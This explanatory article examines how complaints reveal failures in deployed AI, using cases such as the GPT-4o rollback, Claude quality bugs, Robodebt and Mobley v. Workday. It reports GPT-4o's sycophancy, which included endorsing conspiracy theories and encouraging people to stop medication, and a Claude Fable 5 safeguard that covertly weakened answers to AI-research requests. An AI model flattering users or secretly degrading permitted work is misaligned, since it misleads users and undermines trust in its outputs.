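# Detecting failures in AI systems that the people affected cannot see

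## What do complaints contribute to monitoring a deployed AI system?

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system after an organisation has put it into use. It covers automatic checks for errors and delays, repeated testing, studies of how people work with the system, and collecting complaints. Organisations also test AI systems before release, but mostly under controlled conditions, and a model can respond differently to the same input. Some failures therefore appear only when people start to rely on the results, and those people are often the first to notice.

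The developer of an AI system is the organisation that builds the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on its customers, applicants, patients or citizens. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT, while a bank that buys a credit-scoring model from a software firm is only the deployer. An affected person is anyone whose outcome the system changes, including people who don't use it. For example, when a doctor records appointments with an AI note-taking product, the patient isn't a user but may be harmed by a wrong dose in the notes. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the loved ones of ChatGPT's users may also count as affected people.

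The gap between users and affected people is widest with embedded AI, meaning a model that works inside a product or procedure, out of sight of the people it affects. Such models rank search results, filter messages, score applications and route calls. An organisation learns about failures partly from affected people's complaints, which include reports, appeals and public protests. How useful these complaints are depends heavily on whether people can see what the model does, and the fullest accounts of such complaints come from products where people can.

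### Where complaints fit among other kinds of monitoring

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4), an overview of the field. The report draws on three online workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025. One brought together 33 specialists from federal agencies, another 26 outside experts, and the largest 157 people from companies, universities and evaluation groups. The staff also reviewed the literature, starting from 23 papers and ending with 87, and two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme. The report is a good guide to what practitioners worry about, but it does not measure how well their monitoring works.

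Rao and colleagues arrive at six categories:

- Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended.
- Operational monitoring checks whether the infrastructure delivers a consistent service.
- Human factors monitoring looks at how people and the system interact, including the quality of outputs and how transparent the system is to people.
- Security monitoring looks for openings to attack and misuse.
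- Compliance monitoring compares the system with laws, standards and guidelines.
- Large-scale impacts monitoring follows wide downstream effects, for example on human flourishing.

A complaint could bear on any of the six. Rao and colleagues treat user feedback mainly under human factors. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, and they suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject.

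Complaints are useful partly because the alternatives are often poor. An organisation needs ground truth (the correct answers or real outcomes) to check a system's outputs directly. After deployment, ground truth often arrives late, costs a lot or does not exist. A person who reports a wrong answer supplies a small piece of it for free.

Some people are more likely to report problems than others, though. One workshop participant warned that people will ignore automated requests such as pop-up surveys, or that only the unhappy will respond. Citing earlier work by Dai and coauthors, Rao and colleagues add that people may not report when reporting takes too much effort or when they do not know that they can. The system looks worse than it is when mostly unhappy people respond, but better than it is when harmed people stay silent, and an organisation that has only complaints cannot tell which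 bias is larger. Participants also asked how to reduce the checking that end users have to do, which Rao and colleagues leave as an open question.

The NIST document raises two further concerns that apply more directly to embedded AI. Models are often part of larger systems and workflows, which also need monitoring and which benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, do not currently cover. Some harm is also spread so thinly across thousands of people that no single person could observe it, a problem Paeth and coauthors raised about incident databases, the public collections of AI failures. Participants also asked at what point an AI feature in a commercial product becomes too marginal to need monitoring. Waiting for complaints is a poor way to answer that question when nobody notices the feature.

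### The GPT-4o episode

Complaints worked well as a signal in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honesty. People posted many examples. Some were merely irritating, but Dai and colleagues also mention responses that endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged users to stop taking their medication. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described uncritical praise for virtually any idea from a user. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

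OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Its staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

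OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks did not stop the update before launch. Before a launch, the company ran offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality), safety evaluations, hands-on trials by experienced staff, and an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process. The safety evaluations mostly covered high-stakes subjects, such as suicide and health, and harm by malicious users. In the A/B test, users seemed to like the new model.

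The hands-on trials came closest to detecting the sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but they were concerned with its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on favourable numbers over the impressions of a few people, and later called this the wrong decision.

User feedback also helped cause the failure. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so training pushed the model toward the kind of response that people had rated highly. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test had much the same weakness because it also counted thumbs ratings and preferences, and flattery tends to raise scores that measure how much people like a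 response.

The type of feedback therefore matters. A thumbs-up records a person's reaction to one response as they read it. The public posts included examples, which a count of ratings lacks, and often came from people who were looking for problems. Dai and colleagues describe users who gave the chatbot deliberately absurd or dangerous prompts to see how far it would go in agreeing with them.

It is harder to establish how far the posts alone forced the rollback. Dai and colleagues call user feedback essential in this case and argue that OpenAI noticed the problem because enough people complained about the same thing. OpenAI thanked the users who spoke up, but it lists user feedback as one of several signals its staff watched that weekend and does not say how much each counted. Dai and colleagues also point out that sycophancy was unusually well suited to social media, because it seemed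 to affect everyone and a screenshot of it could be very funny or very alarming. A flaw that affected few users and made for dull posts would have been much less likely to get noticed.

### Fainter faults and noisier complaints

Around the start of September 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began investigating degraded responses. According to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), one bug had lowered the quality of a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 responses from 5 August to 4 September, with a growing effect from 29 August. A second bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Opus 3. The company said detailed user reports helped it identify and isolate the bugs. Even so, the first bug lasted more than three weeks at a low level, and Anthropic fixed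 it within a week of its getting worse. Anthropic gave no complaint counts, so the dates only suggest that a fault must reach a certain size before complaints expose it. This is plausible because someone who gets a single poor answer from a system whose answers always vary has little reason to suspect a bug.

That autumn, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, said publicly that it had got worse around mid-September. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written for the Codex team, reports that neither the team's own use of the tool nor its main product metrics gave any immediate sign of a decline. The team investigated anyway, rebuilding the feedback command so that engineers could trace a report to the exact conversation and the hardware that had processed it. The engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

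The team traced the complaints to several small faults rather than one large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Accuracy fell when the software repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space. A subtle bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in what the team estimated was under 0.25% of sessions. Other complaints were useful even though they seemed wrong. Users said that tasks took longer, while the team's measurements showed that response times had improved. In a few of the reported sessions, however, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. The users had noticed a real problem but misjudged its extent or cause, which is probably common.

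The noise was worse in the spring of 2026, when programmers complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the trouble to three unrelated changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. On 26 March it made a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model kept losing the record of why it had done things. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep responses short, which made the code worse. Each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a vague, patchy decline.

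Anthropic began investigating reports in early March. At first its staff found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. The March bug had passed human and automated code review, several layers of tests and a period of use by employees, partly because two unrelated internal changes hid it. Even after the company began tracing the bug, it needed more than a week to confirm the cause. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the brevity instruction, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic credited people who had used its feedback command or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce with finding these problems. OpenAI had already moved all its internal use of Codex onto the customers' setup during its autumn investigation, and Anthropic promised that a larger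 share of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code.

Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions and that others felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses to their complaints. Customers who leave also stop reporting problems. Most of those who stayed with Claude Code kept the lower reasoning setting even after Anthropic made it easier to see and change. They may have been content with it or never thought about it. Anthropic restored the higher default because other users objected.

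In June 2026, AI researchers and developers objected to a safeguard that Anthropic had built into its new model, Claude Fable 5. The safeguard detected requests aimed at developing frontier language models and made the responses less effective without notifying the user. Critics accused the company of "secret sabotage", as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic apologised and said that it would make the safeguard visible. The critics were objecting to a published policy, which Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, notes was in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's testing and safeguards. A researcher who received a deliberately weakened response would have had great difficulty telling it from an ordinary weak one, so without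 the system card there might have been very little protest.

### Four conditions for a useful complaint

The people who complained in these episodes mostly had four advantages. One was that they saw the output, which was a chat response or a block of code.

Users could also judge the output, at least roughly. Programmers could see whether code failed by running it, and regular users remembered how the tool had performed a month earlier. This condition is the least reliable of the four. Many people enjoyed the flattering version of GPT-4o, and Fable 5's users could not detect the safeguard even though they saw every word of the output.

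The people who complained knew which product the output came from, so their complaint went to a company that could act on it, and with luck to an engineer who could look up the session.

They could also compare their experiences with other people's. Dai and colleagues observe that one person's bad experience does not by itself imply a problem with the system, but many similar reports may. Comparison helps the complainant as much as the company, because someone who suspected bad luck or their own clumsy question gets some reason to think otherwise and write in.

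Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a job, a model ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 30. One well-qualified applicant comes 212th because the model misread an unusual career history. The applicant gets a polite rejection or hears nothing. They never see the ranking, and they couldn't judge whether it was wrong, because they know nothing about the other 399 applicants and good candidates are often rejected. They don't know that a model was involved or who developed it, so any complaint would be about the employer. The other applicants the model misread are strangers to them and got the same uninformative email.

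Dai and colleagues sketch a possible remedy for a similar case, a bank's loan algorithm. A nonprofit would collect reports from the bank's applicants and look for a group that suffers disproportionate harm, such as financially healthy Black applicants who are denied loans at a higher rate. But people have to suspect a problem before they report it, and the job applicant has no particular reason to suspect one. The employer therefore gets no complaint from the applicant, whether or not the model ranked them correctly.

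## Where is a complaint lost when people cannot see the AI?

The job applicant whom the model ranked 212th never got as far as deciding whether to complain. A person who is harmed has to notice the harm, connect it with an automated system, find somewhere to report it and take the trouble to do so. Someone then has to pass the report to a person who can fix the model. It helps to know at which step the most complaints are lost, because a better complaint form does not help people who have not noticed a problem.

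The legal scholars Felstiner, Abel and Sarat described much of this sequence in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980). To understand why so few injuries turn into disputes, they divided the path into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming means recognising that an experience has injured you. Blaming means holding someone else responsible and believing that something could be done about it. Claiming means asking that person or organisation for a remedy. A dispute begins only when the other side refuses, and delay can amount to a refusal.

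In one of their examples, shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years in the job. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they began to see their condition as a problem. They had felt the symptoms all along, but had no way of knowing that things could have been otherwise. Rejected job applicants are in a similar position, since most people expect most of their applications to fail.

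Felstiner and colleagues argue that most cases drop out early and that naming may be the critical step. They offer mainly a framework, with little new data, and explain why data are hard to get. A researcher who asks workers about their breathing may change what the workers notice. An employer that asked applicants whether software had misjudged them would have the same problem. Researchers can sometimes avoid it by using records. For example, they can find house buyers with unfair loan contracts by reading the contracts, whether or not the buyers have noticed the unfair terms.

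When an employer or a bank uses embedded AI, a person can blame the organization without suspecting that software was involved. If they complain to it, the complaint may still have to be passed on several times before it reaches whoever built the model.

### What the affected person sees

Naming depends on what is in front of the person, and this differs between the common uses of embedded AI.

| Use | What the affected person sees | What they would need to see in order to complain |
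|---|---|---|
| Search | A full page of plausible results. A person or business ranked low sees nothing. | The results further down, or their own position and who came above them |
| Filtering | An inbox or feed without the message. The sender sees only that it was sent. | A list of what the filter removed |
| Scoring | An acceptance, a refusal, a price or silence | The score, the information behind it and how similar people scored |
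| Routing | A queue, a wait or a department | Where the system sent similar cases and how long those people waited |

A system that ranks applicants can in practice determine whom a human evaluates by setting who appears on the first few pages, according to *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a study of how people assign blame for harm caused by algorithms. Ranking can look milder than rejection because nobody formally turns the applicant down, and the recruiter may believe that a human made every decision.

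People notice that something is missing only when they expected it. Someone who requests a password reset and receives nothing knows within minutes that something has gone wrong, and probably checks the spam folder. If the spam filter removes an unexpected message from a recruiter, the recipient has no reason to look for it, and the recruiter assumes that the candidate was not interested. Each has half of the evidence, but not enough to suspect a fault. Likewise, people don't notice when a property search leaves out a flat or a shop's model offers a discount only to other customers.

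Complaints about a filter will mostly be about junk that gets through, because people rarely see the good messages it blocks. A company that adjusted its filter until the complaints stopped would tend to make it stricter, and so would lose more good messages.

### Ten thousand failures

A calculation shows how quickly the losses at each step compound. Suppose a chatbot and an embedded scoring model each fail 10,000 people. Each share below applies only to the people who completed the previous step. The shares are invented, and real ones would vary by product and by person.

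| Step | Chatbot: share | Chatbot: people left | Embedded scorer: share | Embedded scorer: people left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | 0.6 | 6,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Attribute it to the system | 0.9 | 5,400 | 0.05 | 50 |
| Find a channel | 0.5 | 2,700 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Report | 0.1 | 270 | 0.1 | 1 |

The chatbot's operator receives 270 reports and the scorer's operator receives one, although the two systems failed equally often and their users were equally willing to report a failure once they had found a way to do so. If people report independently, there is a 37% chance that the scorer's operator receives no reports.

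Attribution accounts for most of the gap, a factor of 18, compared with 6 for noticing and 2.5 for finding a channel. Better channels would therefore help the scorer's operator only a little. Even if everyone who blamed the system used a channel, the operator would hear from 50 people out of 10,000, while the chatbot's operator would hear from 5,400. Felstiner and colleagues had a similar worry about efforts to widen access to the courts, which come late in the process and help people who have already recognised an injury and blamed someone for it. They suspected that social position affects who gets that far.

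The calculation is weak because it assumes that people must blame the system before they can complain. A rejected applicant can complain about the rejection without blaming the system. Without this attribution step, the scorer's operator would receive 20 complaints instead of one, though their usefulness would depend on what the operator did with them.

### How many people know that AI is involved?

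Surveys give some idea of how often people recognise AI, though mostly in consumer products. According to Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?*, a Gallup and Telescope survey conducted in late 2024 and published in January 2025 found that about 99% of the Americans questioned used at least one product with AI features every week, but only 36% realised that these products used AI. The products included navigation apps and virtual assistants, which are among the easier cases to recognise because people choose to open them and can see what they do.

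Other results that Brookings collects suggest that people have some awareness of AI. In a Pew Research Center survey, 57% of US adults said that they interacted with AI at least several times a week, while only 33% said that they had ever used a chatbot, so many people evidently recognise AI outside a chat window. But people can know that a product contains AI without knowing that the AI caused a particular bad result, so the share who could attribute a failure to AI is probably lower than either survey suggests.

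In 2015 Eslami and coauthors studied 40 Facebook users and found that more than half did not know that an algorithm selected the posts in their feed. Some had noticed that a friend's posts were missing and attributed this to a cooling friendship rather than to the algorithm. Far more people have probably heard of feed algorithms by now, but hearing about them does not tell anyone which posts are missing.

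These studies covered products that people choose to use. They don't show how many job applicants, patients or benefit claimants know that a model has assessed them, and those groups have fewer clues. Nong and coauthors, cited by Brookings, found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models by 2023. Only 61% of those hospitals evaluated the models for accuracy, and 44% for bias. Hospitals that did not make these checks would have had to rely more on patients' complaints to find errors, yet a patient whom a model wrongly marked as low-risk would see only an ordinary appointment or wait.

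### Complaints about the outcome alone

People often complain about outcomes without knowing what caused them. Two government systems, one in Michigan and one in Australia, show how far such complaints can go. Michigan's was a claims-processing program and Australia's relied on simple arithmetic, so neither was a modern AI model, but both automatically made decisions about large numbers of people. Those people had an unusually strong reason to object, because the government was demanding money from them.

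Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to handle unemployment insurance. For almost two years, it decided many fraud cases without human involvement. It covered cases dating back to 2007, as Government Technology reports, and used data converted from older systems. In August 2015, the public radio station Michigan Public (2015) reported that the system had a growing number of critics, while state officials maintained that it was saving money and catching fraud.

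The appeals contained strong evidence of a fault. The state's Auditor General found that only 8% of the fraud findings survived on appeal and that the state had never notified many of the people concerned (Michigan Public, 2016). Administrative law judges mentioned the data problem in many decisions, according to Government Technology. But each judge was deciding one claimant's case, and a ruling in that claimant's favor did not correct the program.

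An agency can easily treat such rulings as unconnected. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) notes that claimants often present facts at a hearing that the agency did not have before. That is a reasonable explanation for any single reversal, but a much less convincing one when judges reject more than nine findings in ten. Only someone who counts the rulings together will see that figure.

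The same review covered cases from October 2013 to August 2015 and found 4,955 that had gone through appeals and 62,784 in which the person had not appealed. The computer program alone had decided 40,195 of the unappealed cases, and the agency reversed 85% of those fraud findings. An investigator had also worked on the other 22,589, and the agency reversed 44% of those. These percentages imply that about 44,000 of the unappealed fraud findings were wrong. Even if every appealed finding was also wrong, appeals would have covered only about a tenth of the wrong findings.

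Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that an earlier, partial review had put the error rate at 93%. Both figures need careful interpretation. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, in most of the reversed cases the person had received too much money but had not intended fraud. Some of these people may have recognised the overpayment and concluded that the state was right. They knew the outcome and could have judged part of it, but the mistake was in the system's assumption about their intentions.

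Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, produced errors because it averaged people's income. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would give them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, even when they had correctly reported earning nothing. The scheme would then automatically send them a debt notice. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts.

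Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by APRA, the Australian financial regulator. Many recipients also took their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, issued the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. The tribunal found against averaging in 424 cases, according to a minister's answer in parliament recorded in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

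These rulings stayed out of public view because the government did not contest them. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains. The department accepted its individual losses and continued to average other people's incomes. The New Daily reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch had not read the key ruling and told the inquiry that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. Counting losses by type of calculation would have revealed the problem without anyone having to read them all.

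The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended that the welfare agencies set up systems to identify significant tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier rulings, and that frontline staff have better ways to report problems to management. Staff who take calls from many affected people may recognise a pattern that a single caller cannot see.

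An organisation can lose a complaint through poor record-keeping, but it can also receive one and decline to act on it, so better sorting would not have solved everything. In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a former senior official had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, during an investigation in 2017. After the finding, the member of parliament Kate Chaney, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), called for stronger regulation of automated decisions.

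The objection is therefore partly right, because people can complain about outcomes, and in both places their complaints eventually helped to expose the system. But these people had received a formal accusation or a bill from a named sender, about earnings they knew at least as well as the government did. Even then, their complaints took years to have much effect. An applicant who receives a polite rejection has none of these advantages.

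### Guessing that software was involved

Occasionally someone works out from the outcomes that a machine may be responsible. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, a supplier of human resources systems. He was turned down every time, according to his complaint as summarised by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Another was for a job whose requirements allegedly matched those of the contract work he was already doing at the same company.

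Mobley had clues that most applicants lack. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that no human read the application. He could see that the employers shared a supplier, because their application pages all ran on Workday's platform. He had also applied often enough to see something like a pattern. Someone with five rejections from five employers, each using a different supplier, would have had much less evidence.

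His inference was reasonable but far from conclusive. An employer can reject people automatically without AI, using a simple rule such as a required licence, and a run of rejections can have many causes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took his allegations as true only to decide whether the case could continue. It allowed discrimination claims to go forward on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers. This gave an applicant a possible way to sue the company that supplied the software, not just the employer that used it.

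In May 2025 the judge in the case provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join an age discrimination claim if Workday's AI features had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Applicants could not know whether this had happened, so the court's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) set up a procedure in stages. Applicants first list the employers they applied to through Workday. An independent administrator then compares their list with Workday's list of employers that used the AI features. Finally, the lawyers ask the employers what the software recommended for each person who joined.

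HR Dive reports that the plaintiffs wanted applicants to choose from a list of all employers that used Workday. Workday objected that this would be "unfairly prejudicial" to its customers, and the judge agreed that it could be. Workday's list of employers with AI features went to the administrator instead. The notice inviting people to join the lawsuit went out on social media, not on the Workday platform where they had applied. So even a person with a lawyer and a court order depends on the supplier and the employer to establish that the AI assessed them.

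The case is still undecided. In June 2026 the judge ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). By November more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, and Workday asked the judge to break up the group. Workday's arguments, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), are that there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined, and that the employers made all the decisions. The court is due to hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

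Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. If those numbers are correct, more than four in five of these employers were not using the features. This helps Workday, since it suggests that many people may be blaming software that never assessed them. It does not establish that the software was fair, because most applicants get rejection or silence from any employer, and they could easily report the same outcomes even if the rates differed. Complaints may therefore mislead a deployer trying to learn from them, since even people who strongly suspect AI may name the wrong system and have no practical way of checking. Some laws now require organisations to tell people when they use AI in a decision, which might reduce the guessing.

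### From the deployer to the developer

A complaint that reaches the deployer still has to reach the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic could trace reports about their coding tools to particular sessions because they ran both the model and the product. A hospital, bank or employer that buys a model usually cannot inspect it in the same way, and the developer does not see the complaint.

Suppose a qualified applicant complains to an employer. A recruiter rereads the application, agrees and offers an interview. This satisfies the applicant, but the model will make the same mistake with the next person. The recruiter may not know that the model's ranking caused the problem. If they do suspect it, the fault could lie in the model, the employer's settings or a badly written job description. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday, for instance, told the court that two different companies built the three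 disputed features and that each customer switches them on and configures them.

Developers learn how people use their models only if a deployer monitors this, or hears about it from its own customers, and shares what it learns. This finding comes from a 2024 review, cited by Rao and colleagues, of transparency among developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Deployers may have good reasons not to share this information. Activity logs can contain personal data that the law forbids them to share without consent, and a supplier may have promised its business customers that their data will stay private. Even people who want to report a problem may not know where to send it. One participant in the NIST workshops was unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

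If deployers passed on one complaint in ten, again an invented figure, the developer of the embedded scorer would receive one report for every 100,000 failures. Complaints are also less informative when they are spread among many deployers. If 200 employers use the same model and each receives one complaint about an unusual career history, each sees an isolated case. Only someone who could see all 200 complaints together would recognize a likely fault in the model. The developer is the natural candidate, but at that rate it would receive only about 20 of them, probably without the applications that would explain what went wrong.

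Open-weight models weaken the link further. Their developers publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer then has no logs of its own and may not know that a particular deployer exists. The deployer may also have trained the model further, so either of them might be responsible for a fault. If the developer corrects a mistake, it can publish a new version, but it cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. Open weights also have advantages for monitoring, provided the deployer wants to use them and has staff who know how. A deployer that runs the model itself can keep complete records, repeat a failed case exactly and let an outside expert examine the model without asking the developer.

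AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can also remove the affected person from the first step. Suppose a person asks an agent to find a cheaper insurance policy. One insurer's model wrongly classifies the person as high-risk and returns an expensive quote, so the agent discards it and recommends another company. The person is pleased with the short list of reasonable offers they see, although they might have paid less. The insurer knows only that a customer did not buy. No human looks at the bad quote, and the agent has no instruction to question it.

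Outsiders also have difficulty establishing what an agent did. Rao and colleagues report that identifiers for agents are not yet standardised, which makes unexpected activity hard to follow. More detailed records would help but could expose the user, since timestamps and a list of actions may identify someone even without a name. Agents might still be better than people at making complaints. An agent can keep every quote it receives, repeat a request with one detail changed and file a report with little effort. If many people's agents pooled such records, they could reveal a fault that none of their users would have noticed. This would work only if somebody told the agents to look for faults and the insurer accepted their reports.

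## What do complaint counts say about the true rate of failure?

Some complaints get through all these steps, and the deployer can count them. The number it should expect is a product of three others:

complaints = decisions × failure rate × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the share of real failures that someone reports. A bank knows how many loan decisions its model made last month and how many complaints arrived, but it doesn't know the failure rate or the reporting rate. If the model made 100,000 decisions and drew 10 complaints, it may have failed 100 people, one in ten of whom complained, or 10,000 people, one in a thousand of whom complained. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more data of the same kind do not solve it. After ten years, the bank would have about 1,200 complaints and a good estimate of the product of the two rates, but it still could not separate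 them.

If every complaint is justified, the number of complaints sets a minimum for the number of failures, so 10 complaints mean at least 10 failures. That minimum no longer holds if some people complain about correct decisions. If one in every 10,000 correctly treated applicants complains, a model that makes no mistakes would still get 10 complaints from 100,000 applicants.

The trend in complaint counts is useful only if the share of failures that people report stays the same, and a news story or a new contact form can change that share suddenly. In medicine, for example, *Why are there deadly drugs?* reports that the number of serious drug reactions reported to the US Food and Drug Administration rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, and that reports of serious events grew four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. Either more harmful prescribing or more diligent reporting would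 produce that pattern.

An absence of complaints is even weaker evidence. Two hypothetical models might each make 100,000 decisions a month, with one failing 0.2% of people and the other 2%. At a reporting rate of 2.7%, the chatbot's rate in the earlier invented calculation, they would draw about 5 and 54 complaints a month, which is enough to tell them apart. At the embedded scorer's rate of 0.01%, they would draw 0.02 and 0.2. The probability of a month without complaints would then be 98% for the better model and 82% for the worse one. Someone who initially thought they were equally likely to have either model should, after such a month, put the chance of having the better one at 54%. A year without complaints would be more informative, but only to someone who already knew the reporting rate.

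### Reporting rates in medicine

Drug regulators have faced this problem for much longer than AI companies. They depend heavily on spontaneous reports, which doctors and patients send in when they suspect that a medicine has caused harm. To find the reporting rate, researchers need a separate count of the harm. For a glaucoma medicine and a brand of artificial tears, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, compared the reactions reported spontaneously per 10,000 daily doses sold with those an active surveillance study had found per 10,000 daily doses used.

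Studies of drug safety reporting usually find that most adverse reactions go unreported. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which the median under-reporting rate was 94%. Even severe reactions can go mostly unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes over six years.

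The same review has more encouraging figures from Australia. Staff at one centre had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions to drugs, and a study of 80 patients with anaphylaxis found reports for 47.5%. The Australian reporting rate for skin reactions was 18 times the Canadian one. The Canadian study covered the whole country and the Australian one a single centre, so the contrast may exaggerate how much the two countries differ. It is still a good reason not to estimate the true number of failures by dividing a complaint count by a reporting rate from somewhere else.

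Drug reactions are also relatively easy to report. The patient feels the reaction, the doctor knows which drug the patient took, and a national office accepts reports. Someone whom a model has scored wrongly has none of these advantages, so 6% is probably far too high for embedded AI, though nobody seems to have measured the true figure.

The closest measurement comes from a product whose output people can see. An AI scribe is a program that writes up a medical appointment. At a large US hospital system, physicians could comment on each note inside the app. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) found written comments on 467 of 50,123 appointments (0.93%). Of the 470 physicians, 415 never commented and one commented 151 times. A cluster of 67 comments about sleep medicine appears to reflect a single specialist, so it is weak evidence that the scribe is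 especially bad at sleep medicine.

The 0.93% is a rate per appointment, and no one knows how many appointments included a mistake by the scribe. After removing comments unrelated to safety, the researchers had 390 left, including 72 about medication errors. If the scribe made a safety-relevant mistake in 5% of appointments, physicians reported roughly 16% of the mistakes. If it made one in 50% of appointments, they reported 1.6%. Dai and colleagues point out that a physician may simply correct the note and move on, so a lack of comments doesn't mean there were no safety concerns.

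### Repeat reports of the same incident

Cities have a similar difficulty with fallen trees and potholes. New York's 311 system, which takes residents' requests for city services, receives more than 3 million reports a year. If a neighbourhood sends in few reports about its trees, the trees may be healthy or the residents may not bother to call. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that an analyst can use the reports to distinguish these explanations only by keeping the duplicates.

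Once someone has reported a fallen tree, we know it has fallen, so the rate at which other people report the same tree shows how readily residents report problems. The idea comes from ecology, where repeated sightings of the same species help researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen.

Liu and colleagues assume that reports of an existing incident form a Poisson process, which means that they arrive independently of each other at a constant average rate, λ. For each incident *i*, let *s* be the time of the first report, *e* the time when observation ends, and *M* the number of further reports in between. The best estimate of the rate is then

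λ = (sum of all *M*) ÷ (sum of all *e* − *s*)

or the total number of duplicates divided by the total time spent waiting for them. Suppose the city observes three fallen trees for 10, 20 and 30 days after their first reports and receives 2, 0 and 1 further reports. The estimate is 3 ÷ 60, or 0.05 reports a day. The average delay between a tree's fall and its first report is 1 ÷ λ, here 20 days, even though nobody recorded when any tree fell. If a tree lies in the street for 20 days, the chance that nobody reports it at all is e⁻¹, about 37%. The reporting rate for such trees is therefore 63%, and the city can use it to estimate how many it never heard about.

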